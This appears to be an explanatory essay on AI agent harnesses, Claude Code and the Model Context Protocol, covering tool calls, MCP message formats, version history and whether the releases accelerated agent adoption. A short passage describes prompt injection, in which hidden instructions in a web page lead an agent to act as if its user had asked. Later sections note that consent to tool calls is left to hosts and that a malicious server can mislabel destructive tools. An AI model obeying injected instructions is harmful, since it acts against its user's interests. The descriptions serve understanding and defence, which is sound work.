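# Claude Code, the Model Context Protocol and the Spread of AI Agent Capabilities

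## What an AI agent is made of, and what counts as acceleration

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, has other software carry them out and reads the results until it finishes a task. Agents search databases, fill in forms and send emails, though people use them most for writing software. Two releases by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, are now widely used by people who build and use agents. In November 2024 the company published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. In February 2025 it released Claude Code, a proprietary agent for programmers. Competitors adopted the protocol and copied parts of the coding agent, which raises the question of whether Anthropic sped up the spread of capable AI agents, and by how much. Answering it requires knowing the parts of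 an agent, because the two releases added to only some of them, and finding a more precise term than "accelerate".

### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing text piece by piece, and by itself it can do nothing else. If asked to repair a faulty program, it can write a correction, but a person must then paste the correction into the right file, test it and give the model any error message.

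A tool call takes over that task. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The model can then include in its reply a structured request to run one of them with specific arguments. Ordinary software outside the model runs the function and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts these functions into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance.

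Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* follows one job from start to finish. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of code and the tests are short programs that check whether it works. The surrounding software sends this request to the model along with standing instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far. In the first turn, the model calls Bash, a tool that runs commands in the computer's terminal, to run the project's tests. Three fail, and the software passes the output back. In the second turn, the model calls a tool to read auth.ts and its test file. In the third, it calls an editing tool to change auth.ts, then runs the tests again, and all three pass. The model then replies in plain text that it has fixed the bug. The loop ends because this reply contains no tool call.

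Nobody wrote that sequence down in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses this to distinguish agents from what it calls workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of steps and the model only fills them in. The loop also gives the model an outside check, since the tests pass or fail regardless of what the model predicts. The developer can limit how long the loop runs. Anthropic's software sets no limit by default, but a cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped this job before the edit.

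Everything in the example apart from the model is the harness, which some writers call a scaffold. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven such systems, most of them coding agents, and found that each required design decisions in the same seven areas: the loop itself, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety controls, the use of subordinate agents, and the ways users can add their own functions. The distinction between model and harness matters here because either can be changed without changing the other. Anthropic writes in its glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness also determines whether a tool call runs at once, waits for the user's approval or fails. When it blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message as the result and usually tries another approach.

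In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the loop by hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. The model may follow them as if they came from its user. Stein points out that the damage depends on the agent's tools, since it can act on a malicious instruction only if it has a suitable tool, such as one that sends emails or transfers cryptocurrency.

### The protocol and the coding agent

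David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* described the duplicated work of building a custom connection between every new data source and every AI application. Under the protocol, the owner of a data source writes one small program, called a server, that any application following the standard can use. Anthropic released the specification with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems, and said it aimed to help models "produce better, more relevant responses". In the failing-test example, MCP would be used if the bug report were in a company's issue tracker. A server for the tracker would add entries to the model's list of tools, and the loop would work as before.

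Claude Code is a harness that runs in a programmer's terminal. It reads and edits files, runs tests, and sends finished code to GitHub, where many programmers store and share their work. It can run any command its user could type, so it can do much besides programming (Anthropic, *How Claude Code works*). Anthropic released it as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). The company said it wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding, to inform later models (Anthropic, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). It made Claude Code generally available on 22 May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Live blog*) and added a kit for other developers to build agents on the same core (Anthropic, *Claude 4*).

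### Three meanings of "accelerant"

People who call MCP or Claude Code an accelerant may mean that agents became able to do harder things, that more people put agents to work with wider access and less supervision, or that Anthropic's rivals got the same abilities sooner than they otherwise would have. Any of these can happen without the others. A free connector might let a million people give last year's model access to their email without enabling any agent to do a harder task. A company that built a much better harness and kept it in-house would raise the limit of what agents can do without increasing their deployment.

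Frontier capability, the hardest work that the best available agent can complete, is the easiest of these to test. A tester can keep the model fixed, change the harness or disconnect the MCP servers, and run the same tasks again. Small changes to a harness sometimes matter a good deal. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports on GitHub, they found that the model mishandled file paths once the agent had moved to a different folder. They changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the errors stopped. However, Barbaste and colleagues describe Mini-SWE-Agent, a complete harness of roughly 100 lines, whose makers report results on SWE-bench Verified (a vetted subset) in the same range as systems a thousand times its size. The figures show how far a tiny harness can get, but they are self-reported and come from different models at different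 dates, so they don't show how much a large harness would add to the same model.

Launch announcements seldom make this comparison. Anthropic reported that in early testing Claude Code finished, in one pass, tasks that would normally take 45 minutes or more of manual work. But it announced a new model in the same post and did not separate the model's contribution from Claude Code's. Three months later the company published SWE-bench scores for its Claude 4 models, which it obtained with a simple harness that had two tools, one for terminal commands and one for editing files. Those scores describe the models and have almost no bearing on Claude Code.

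Even a clean test of what Claude Code added has to compare it with whatever programmers would have used in its place. A model with no tools is the wrong baseline, because agents that reason, act and read the result existed before Claude Code and the Model Context Protocol were released, as did other coding harnesses.

Measuring deployment requires different evidence: how many people use agents, for which tasks, with what access and with how little supervision. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available MCP tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, and estimated their use from downloads. Over that period, the share of use that went to action tools, which let agents change things, rose from 27% to 65%. However, a download does not prove that any agent ever called the tool. The data are also weak evidence of acceleration, because they begin in the month Anthropic published the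 protocol and cover only MCP tools, leaving no earlier period or comparison group. Some of those tools must have replaced connections that developers would otherwise have written using another method.

One of Stein's examples is an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar, which appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. For someone willing to install the unofficial server, MCP brought calendar access forward by four or eight months, depending on which chatbot they would have waited for. This assumes that the built-in tools would have come when they did without MCP. If MCP's popularity pushed the two companies to build them, the true figure is larger.

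The remaining meaning of acceleration concerns rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how governments could verify a halt in AI development, models a leading developer with capability F(t) and a follower with capability F_B(t), so the capability gap is G(t) = F(t) − F_B(t). The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the leak or spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. The paper distinguishes the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability, from the catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could stop work and still be ahead.

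Suppose the leader is at 100, the follower is at 80, and δ is 0.05. Diffusion then gives the follower one point in the first month, on top of its own research. If the leader passed 80 eight months ago, the calendar lag is eight months. If the follower now averages five points a month, including diffusion, it reaches 100 in four months, which is the catch-up time. A publicly released tool could shorten the catch-up time if rivals copied its design, which amounts to a higher δ, or used it to do their own research faster.

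However, a better way to connect tools may do little or nothing to narrow the gap between leader and follower. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which deals with the cost of training models, separates an access effect from a performance effect. When training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The biggest spender can also reach levels that nobody had reached before. The paper does not discuss harnesses, but by analogy, a better way to connect tools helps the leader as well as the follower.

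Dates and copying are the evidence to look for. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same harnesses three months apart and found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had copied Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks word for word. Hooks are the points where a user's own scripts can intervene. OpenAI had also built an importer for Claude Code's sessions and settings. This is good evidence that design ideas spread from Claude Code to Codex, but it does not show how many months OpenAI saved, which depends on when its engineers would have built something equivalent without an example to copy.

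All three meanings of acceleration share a difficulty. Agents improved and spread quickly after 2024, but the models inside them were improving too, so a rise after a release may have little to do with that release. Measuring acceleration requires estimating what would have happened if Anthropic had released neither the protocol nor the tool. For frontier capability, experimenters can approximate part of this by running the same model in different harnesses. For deployment and catch-up time, no such experiment is possible, and the best available evidence is indirect, such as what rivals were already building and how fast comparable tools spread.

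People who study AI safety have had this argument before, about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Paul Christiano defended work on it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, partly on the ground that simpler methods worked nearly as well. One estimate in the discussion of the post was that ChatGPT alone had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The reply was that the public had underrated language models and would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared, so the $10 billion did not measure what ChatGPT had changed. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the general claim that pushing capabilities matters little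 if others would soon do the same, and argues that the downsides are much larger than they look. The two sides disagree partly about how soon others would have done the same, and partly about how much a few months matter. Even if a release is known to have moved events forward by six months, those months may be trivial or may be most of the time available for some safeguard.

The question applies to Anthropic in particular because the company justifies its existence by what its *Claude's Constitution* calls "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) identified the danger that safety-motivated research "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". It explained that the company generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress.

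## How the Model Context Protocol works

The protocol exists to save developers work. Without a shared standard, connecting M applications to N services requires a separate connector for each pair, or M × N in total. With the protocol, each application's developer adds support for it once and each service's owner writes one server, so the total is M + N. For 10 applications and 100 services, that is 110 pieces of software instead of 1,000. Anthropic's engineers took some of the idea from the Language Server Protocol, which did a similar job for code editors and programming languages, and credited it in the first edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024).

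The figure of 1,000 is an upper bound, because few applications need every service. If each of the ten applications connects to k services, developers without a standard write 10k connectors, so the standard saves work only if k exceeds 11. A company with only one application would write 100 servers and a client instead of 100 connectors. Most of the saving therefore depends on how many other companies adopt the standard.

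Counting connectors also assumes that each takes the same effort and needs no further work once written. In practice the hard part is often authorization, which is how a service establishes who is calling and what they may do. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) wrote in their post on the July 2026 release that implementers spend most of their integration time on it. The protocol standardises how an application requests access, but each application still needs separate access to each service. Someone who connected all ten applications to all hundred services might still have to grant permission up to 1,000 times.

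The arithmetic also leaves out upkeep. Developers have to update the 110 pieces when the protocol changes as well as when the services behind them change, and the July 2026 version of the protocol broke compatibility with earlier ones. Servers also vary in quality. A model chooses a tool largely by its name and description, which the server's developer writes in ordinary language, so a server can follow every rule and still describe a tool too vaguely for the model to choose it at the right times. Most of the protocol beyond its basic messages is optional, so an application that handles only tools can't use a server's other features.

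### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code or the Claude desktop app. It creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and each client communicates only with its own server. The server can run on the user's own computer or on a company's machines elsewhere. In its launch announcement, however, Anthropic called the whole application a client.

The host keeps the full conversation. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. If an agent asks a calendar server for Tuesday's appointments, the server gets the date but not the discussion that led to the request. However, this prevents only direct contact between servers, because the model reads the results from all of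 them and can copy text from one server's result into the arguments it sends to another.

Servers can offer three kinds of feature, called primitives in the specification. Tools are functions that the model can run. Resources are data, such as files or database records, that the user or the model can read. Prompts are ready-made messages and workflows that a user can start. A company's issue tracker might offer a tool that fetches a bug report, a resource containing the team's rules for reporting bugs, and a prompt that begins a weekly review of open bugs. The first edition also included a feature called sampling, which let a server request text from the host's model.

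The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the current specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call a tool on its own, without the user picking it from a menu.

### One exchange, message by message

Take again the programmer whose agent is fixing failing tests, and suppose that the bug report sits in an issue tracker with its own MCP server. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a plain-text format in which a request names a method and its parameters, and the reply carries the same identifying number. The messages below follow the July 2026 specification, but the tool is invented. The client first asks what tools exist:

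```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list",
 "params": {"_meta": {
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The `_meta` block gives the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports, in this case none. Every request has to carry it, though the later example here omits it for brevity. The server replies with its list:

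```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [{
    "name": "get_issue",
    "description": "Fetch one bug report by its number",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {"number": {"type": "integer"}},
      "required": ["number"]}}],
  "ttlMs": 300000, "cacheScope": "private"}}
```

The `inputSchema` describes the tool's arguments in machine-readable form. This tool takes one required argument, a whole number. The last line lets the client reuse the list for five minutes (300,000 milliseconds) before asking again. A server can return a shorter list to a user with fewer permissions, so someone who may only read bug reports never sees a tool for deleting them.

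The protocol specifies the format of both messages, but the next two steps happen inside the host. Typically the host adds the server's list of tools to the model's context window, the text that the model reads before it replies. A long list takes up a lot of that space. The model then replies with a tool call. The maintainers' diagram of the exchange shows this step, but they define no message for it. The model makes the call in its provider's format, using an interface known as function calling that is older than MCP, and the host translates it into MCP's format. The host also has to resolve name clashes, for example when two servers each offer a tool called `search`. The maintainers suggest putting a server's identifier in front of the tool's name.

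The host now has to decide whether to run the call. If it goes ahead, the client sends the request:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_issue", "arguments": {"number": 412}}}
```

The server looks up the report and returns it:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text",
    "text": "Login fails when the password contains a space."}],
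  "isError": false}}
```

The protocol also specifies these two messages. The host again controls what happens to the text, and normally treats it like any other tool's output. The maintainers recommend, but don't require, that clients check a result before passing it to the model and log the calls.

Tool calls can fail in two ways. If the client asks for a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. If the tool exists but there is no issue 412, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a plain-language explanation. The maintainers recommend that clients show these errors to the model, because the model can often correct its mistake and try again. In November 2025 they decided that badly formed arguments, such as a date in the wrong format, count as this second kind of error.

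A server can also reply with a request for user input, such as a missing detail or a confirmation. The client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gave two uses for this in the Model Context Protocol's release post: confirming the cost of a new project before creating it, and confirming a query that would delete data.

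### Who decides whether a tool runs

Anthropic wrote in the first edition of the Model Context Protocol specification that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is not binding, because it is in lower case and the specification follows a convention of internet standards under which words like "must" and "should" are binding only in capitals. Anthropic also conceded that the protocol could not enforce its security principles, and recommended that developers build consent into their own applications. It kept that concession in the November 2025 edition, the last before the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, took over the protocol.

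Under the July 2026 chapter on tools, there "SHOULD" always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call, and applications "SHOULD" ask for confirmation and show clearly when a tool is running. In capitals, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers add that the protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user. They are stricter with servers, which "MUST" validate their inputs, control access and limit how often clients can call their tools.

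One technical reason for leaving consent to the host is that a server could not tell whether a host was complying with a consent requirement. A `tools/call` request looks the same whether a person approved it or the software sent it automatically, and the specification has no standard field for recording an approval. Even the field in which a client identifies itself is unverified, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises servers not to rely on it for security decisions. Asking for a confirmation does not solve this, because the reply also comes from the client and the server cannot verify it.

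The maintainers have also begun to design for agents that work without a user present. On 10 November 2026 the Model Context Protocol blog described a draft extension for moving files between clients and servers. The host gets the user's approval before a file leaves; if no user is present, "agent policy" determines whether the transfer can go ahead. MCP therefore gives an agent access to a tool without determining how closely anyone supervises its use. Two people can connect the same server, one approving every call and the other letting every call run without approval, and the server will receive identical messages from both.

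### From local programs to remote services

The protocol has had five versions, each named by date, starting with 5 November 2024. At launch Anthropic supported only local servers in its desktop app and promised tools for running remote ones later. A local server usually communicates through stdio, where the host starts the server as a program on the same computer and exchanges text with it directly. It needs no login system of its own because it can take any password or key from the computer's settings, but every user has to install and run a copy.

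The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol made remote servers much more practical. The maintainers replaced the original method of connecting over the web with a more flexible one, Streamable HTTP. They also added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets people give one application limited access to their account on another service without sharing their password. A company could now run one server for all its customers and give each one access to their own data.

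The same revision introduced tool annotations, which let a server label a tool as, for instance, read-only or destructive. A host could use these labels to let harmless calls through and interrupt the user only for risky ones. But the server's author writes the labels, and a malicious author could mark a destructive tool as read-only. Clients therefore "MUST" treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

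Connecting many servers to many clients created new access problems. OAuth gives an application a token, which acts as a temporary key, and a malicious server might obtain a token that works elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol's June 2025 revision required clients to name the server for which they want a token, so that the token does not work with other servers. The revision also let servers ask users questions in the middle of a task and return results as structured data as well as text. It removed support for sending several requests in a single batch, which had been added only three months earlier.

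Before November 2025, the Model Context Protocol had no standard way to run a tool in the background, so a client had to wait for each call to finish, which was awkward if the tool took an hour. That month's revision added experimental support for tasks, in which the server acknowledges a job at once and the client checks on it periodically and collects the result when it is ready. The revision also set out a formal governance structure for the project.

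### The stateless redesign of July 2026

Until the fifth version, a client and server began with a handshake, in which they exchanged the protocol version and features each supported. They could then continue in a session that the server kept track of. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide for the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that this suited the original setting of one application connected to one program on the same computer. It was inconvenient for companies with heavy traffic, which run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, a system that spreads requests among them. If only one copy had a record of a client's session, the company had to send all of that client's requests to that copy or give every copy access to shared storage. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) says both options add cost and make capacity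 harder to change.

The version of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the session. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities, and a server may not rely on anything it learned from an earlier request. Any copy of a server can therefore answer any request. A client can learn a server's features in advance by calling a new method, `server/discover`. Servers must support this method, but clients don't have to use it.

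Some tasks, such as filling a shopping basket, do need information from earlier calls. In the solution proposed by the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, the server creates the basket, returns an identifier for it, and requires that identifier with every later call. The model copies the identifier from the first result into later requests. The maintainers wrote that they found this better than session state hidden in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another, but they published no figures. The method also creates a small security problem, because on a server without a login, anyone who has the identifier can use the basket. The maintainers recommend random identifiers that are hard to guess and that expire.

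Simplifying the protocol also had drawbacks. The maintainers removed the ability to resume a broken stream of results. If the connection fails now, the client loses the reply and has to send the request again, which could repeat an action the server has already carried out. The maintainers also moved tasks out of the core into an optional extension. They marked sampling, logging and roots (a feature that tells servers which folders to work in) for removal, though all three will keep working for at least twelve months. A server that needs a language model should now call a model provider directly instead of using the host's model through sampling.

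Jaiswal based his guide on the release candidate, a near-final draft, and warned readers to check it against the finished text. His table lists OAuth 2.1 as a requirement, but under the final specification, servers and clients that communicate over the web "SHOULD" conform to the authorization rules, and those that use stdio "SHOULD NOT". A remote server with no login can therefore still comply with the protocol.

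Most of the changes to the protocol since 2024 made it easier to run a server for many customers at once or safer to let strangers' software connect to it, so they matter for how widely people deploy agents. None of the changelogs includes a test of whether agents complete harder tasks under a new version. There is little reason to expect a large effect, since the model receives much the same tool descriptions and results as before.

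The 28 July version was still current in late November 2026. On 11 November the Model Context Protocol's maintainers announced that they would normally publish new versions twice a year, in March and September, and scheduled the next one for 30 March 2027.

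## Tool calling before the protocol, and what would have replaced it

Programmers had been connecting language models to tools for about two years when Anthropic published the protocol, and most of its parts already existed. But they lacked a way to describe a tool once and have it work in any company's application. How much the protocol sped up the spread of agents depends on how soon someone else would have created such a standard and persuaded rivals to use it.

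### Research methods, wrappers and plugins

In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, an early form of the agent loop in which a model is prompted to reason, take an action such as a Wikipedia search, read the result and repeat. The prompt described the permitted actions, and a small program picked the chosen action out of the model's reply. In early 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta published Toolformer, a model trained to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools into its own text. For training, they kept only the calls that made the following words easier to predict. Neither group set a format for other people's tools. Each developer has to implement ReAct separately, and Toolformer could use only the tools in its training.

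LangChain, an open-source library that appeared in late 2022, packaged the ReAct pattern for ordinary programmers. A LangChain tool is a function wrapped with a name and a description, which the library passes to the model. This standardised tools for LangChain users but did little for anyone else. Latent Space (2025), a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, found the same limit in many open-source competitors to MCP. These were packages meant to be built into other code, whereas an MCP server sends messages that any program can read.

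OpenAI came closer to a common format in March 2023 with plugins for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, a company offering one needed a web service and two files. The first, a manifest, gave the plugin's name and a description for the model. The second described the web service in OpenAPI, an existing machine-readable standard for documenting such services. ChatGPT added the descriptions to the conversation, and the model decided when to call the service. OpenAI launched with twelve partners, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram. It said it expected open standards to emerge for such interfaces and called its own format an early attempt at one. Two months later Microsoft (2023) adopted the format for Bing and its Copilot assistants, so that one plugin could work in both companies' products.

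OpenAI added function calling in June 2023 for developers building their own applications. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) describes new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to detect when a request needed a function and to reply with the arguments as structured data. This standardised the exchange between one company's models and an application. It did not specify where the function came from or how the application would find it, which MCP covers.

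In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people can make without programming. Makers can connect them to outside services through Actions, and OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* requires an OpenAPI description for each action. The plugin format thus remained in use after plugins ended, but only inside ChatGPT.

MCP also drew on an idea from outside AI, Microsoft's Language Server Protocol (LSP). Osmani's *LSP for AI* describes how every code editor once needed its own support for every programming language. LSP let someone write that support once, as a separate program that any compatible editor could use. In Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers dated the idea for MCP to about July 2024. Soria Parra, who had worked on developer tools for years, was tired of copying text between Claude's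 desktop app and his code editor. He had also been working on an internal project related to LSP, which came to nothing.

The two men took from LSP the JSON-RPC message format, the ability of either side to send requests, and the practice of defining features by how they should appear in an application. That last practice is why MCP separates tools from prompts. They also read complaints about LSP and rejected its unusual way of using JSON-RPC. Soria Parra said they wanted to be "boring" about the parts that did not matter so they could spend their effort on the features.

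### One weather tool, three declarations

OpenAI used a weather function as an example when it announced function calling. The same tool as a ChatGPT plugin would have needed a manifest and an OpenAPI file. The manifest, shortened here, points to the file:

```json
{"schema_version": "v1",
 "name_for_model": "weather",
 "description_for_model": "Get the current weather for a city",
 "api": {"url": "https://weather.example.com/openapi.json"},
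 "auth": {"type": "none"}}
```

The OpenAPI file describes the web service:

```json
{"openapi": "3.1.0",
 "info": {"title": "Weather", "version": "1.0.0"},
 "servers": [{"url": "https://weather.example.com"}],
 "paths": {"/weather": {"get": {
   "operationId": "get_current_weather",
   "description": "Get the current weather for a city",
   "parameters": [
     {"name": "location", "in": "query", "required": true,
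      "schema": {"type": "string"}},
     {"name": "unit", "in": "query",
      "schema": {"type": "string",
                 "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}}]}}}}
```

For function calling, in the format of June 2023, the developer drops the web address and keeps the name, the description and the arguments:

```json
{"name": "get_current_weather",
 "description": "Get the current weather for a city",
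 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "location": {"type": "string"},
     "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
   "required": ["location"]}}
```

An MCP server would declare it like this:

```json
{"name": "get_current_weather",
 "description": "Get the current weather for a city",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "location": {"type": "string"},
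     "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
   "required": ["location"]}}
```

The last two differ in one word, `parameters` against `inputSchema`. MCP changed who writes the declaration and who runs the tool. With function calling, the application's developer writes the declaration, sends it to the model and supplies the code that fetches the weather. With MCP, the weather service's developer writes the declaration and runs the code. The application receives the declaration when it requests the server's list of tools, so its developer doesn't need to know that the service exists.

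Plugins had already moved that work to the service's owner. The main change from plugins to MCP is that the declaration doesn't mention the web. A plugin describes a web service, while an MCP server can get the weather in any way its author likes, including from a file on the user's computer.

Soria Parra and Spahr-Summers gave Latent Space another reason for not simply using OpenAPI, which was that its descriptions are too granular for language models. OpenAI's *Weather.gov example* illustrates the complaint. To get a forecast from the US weather service, the model has to send a latitude and longitude, receive a forecast office and a grid position, and send those back in a second request. An MCP server could combine both requests in one tool, but a plugin's owner could do the same by writing a wrapper designed for language models around the existing service, as OpenAI had suggested.

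They also argued that AI applications would increasingly need connections that keep track of earlier exchanges, which OpenAPI does not provide. This argument is now much weaker, because the maintainers removed sessions from MCP in July 2026. Their remaining argument was that MCP offers resources and prompts as well as tools, but they estimated in the same interview that tool calls accounted for at least 95% of its use. The technical gap between a plugin and a remote MCP server was small in 2025 and has since narrowed.

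### Why plugins faded and the protocol spread

The formats were so similar that they are probably not the explanation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a group of developers in 2023 that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them. Habib published an account of the meeting, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, but later removed it at OpenAI's request, so the remark is now available only in other people's reports. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reported that OpenAI emailed developers in December asking them to turn their plugins into GPTs. According to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* (2024), users could not start new plugin conversations after 19 March 2024 and lost their existing ones on 9 April.

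The problem with plugins was not that they were hard to build. In *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (2023), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described making a plugin for his database software a day after the announcement. MCP's creators claimed that a simple server took about half an hour to build. Gizmodo put the number of plugins in the thousands, so ChatGPT did not lack things to connect to.

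A popular client at launch can't explain MCP's success either, because plugins had a more popular one. When Anthropic released MCP, people could try it only through Claude's desktop app, and they had to edit a configuration file by hand to add a server. Latent Space guessed that only a small percentage of AI engineers had downloaded the app. It also listed MCP's launch partners among the things that surprisingly did not matter.

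Where people used the model may have mattered more. Rickard, in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, paraphrased Altman as saying that many people thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. A plugin brought a service into a chatbot that OpenAI or Microsoft ran. Any developer could add MCP to an application, including a code editor that programmers already used.

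AI Central's *MCP* credits the permissive licence, because competitors could adopt the protocol without giving Anthropic an advantage. This plausibly explains why OpenAI and Google felt free to use it, and rivals might well have refused a proprietary format. But OpenAI's plugin format did not last, even though Microsoft adopted it in 2023 and called it an "open plugin standard". Microsoft was also OpenAI's close partner, so its decision is poor evidence of what Google or Anthropic would have done. MCP was more open in practice, since anyone could write a server and run it the same afternoon without asking Anthropic, whereas OpenAI admitted plugin developers from a waiting list and showed their plugins in its own store.

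Local servers helped with that, because at launch plugins could call only services on the web. The dates fit this explanation fairly well. According to Latent Space, the early excitement about MCP had died down before a workshop at the end of February 2025, whose recording spread widely. The authorization framework for remote servers was still a month away then, so the protocol took off among programmers largely because of local servers.

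The remaining explanation is that models had become good enough. Rickard complained that GPT-4 picked the wrong plugin or failed to chain several calls reliably, and called this the major problem with most agent frameworks of the time. Willison wrote in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* that he used ChatGPT's built-in browser and code tools every day but had not kept using any third-party plugin. By early 2025 developers favoured Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, which could work through a long series of tool calls. AI Central makes much the same argument from timing, that by late 2024 companies wanted AI to do useful work with their real systems.

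With only two cases and half a dozen differences between them, nobody can say precisely how much each difference contributed to the protocol's success. Better models and the freedom to use the protocol in any application seem to have mattered most. Better models would have helped any format that arrived in 2025, which suggests that something else would soon have taken the protocol's place. The second factor makes a replacement seem less certain, because letting every application connect to every tool required a company to give up control of the connection, and OpenAI had chosen to keep it.

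### What would have replaced it

Those who think a standard would have appeared within months anyway can point to how little Anthropic had to invent. Function calling already provided a way to declare tools, LSP provided the architecture, and two engineers went from idea to release in about four months. Service owners were ready to support whichever standard appeared. Zapier, which connects thousands of business applications and was one of the first plugin partners, now sends former users of its plugin to an MCP service. Companies were also willing to copy a rival's format when it suited them. By early 2025, Latent Space noted, Google and Anthropic both advertised compatibility with OpenAI's software kit for calling models.

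Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is the best single piece of evidence on this side. Google published it as an open protocol in April 2025 to let agents from different companies hand work to one another. Each agent publishes a file, called an Agent Card, that lists what it can do and where to reach it. Another agent can then create a task for it and receive updates. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) reports that Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June and that IBM had folded its own competing protocol into A2A by August.

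Google announced A2A five months after MCP appeared, when it had already seen MCP succeed, so A2A's date doesn't show what Google would have done without MCP. MCP's example may have persuaded Google that an open protocol was worth publishing, in which case A2A would have come later without it, or not at all. Alternatively, Google may have chosen communication between agents because MCP already covered connections to tools, in which case Google could plausibly have released its own protocol for tools in April 2025 if MCP had not existed.

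The history before November 2024 suggests a longer delay. MCP was released twenty months after plugins and seventeen months after function calling. The pieces were available for most of that time, and anyone who had written the same connector twice could see the duplicated work, but no company produced a tool standard that its rivals adopted. OpenAI had predicted open standards, yet it moved its developers to GPTs that ran only in ChatGPT. A company with the most popular chatbot has an incentive to do that, because developers who build only for its format give users a reason to stay.

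Start-ups had the opposite difficulty. Latent Space argued that developers distrust a standard from a young company that needs to lock them in, so only a handful of companies could have succeeded. Its author had seen many attempts at a common standard come and go. Even MCP, with a large backer, a detailed specification and early support from several coding tools, lost momentum for about three months. In January 2025, its success looked less certain than it does in hindsight.

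The most useful event for estimating the delay without MCP is the point when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all supported the same way of connecting tools. With MCP, that happened in April 2025, about five months after its release. In a fast alternative, Google publishes a tool protocol that April and its rivals again take five months to accept it, which gives September 2025. In a slow one, no serious candidate appears until early 2026. Each company then has its own connectors to protect, and agreement takes nine months, until about October 2026. The delay is therefore between five and eighteen months, and a figure near the middle seems most likely. This is a rough judgement based on a few dates, and it leaves out the possibility that two or three incompatible standards would have persisted for years, which would make the delay longer.

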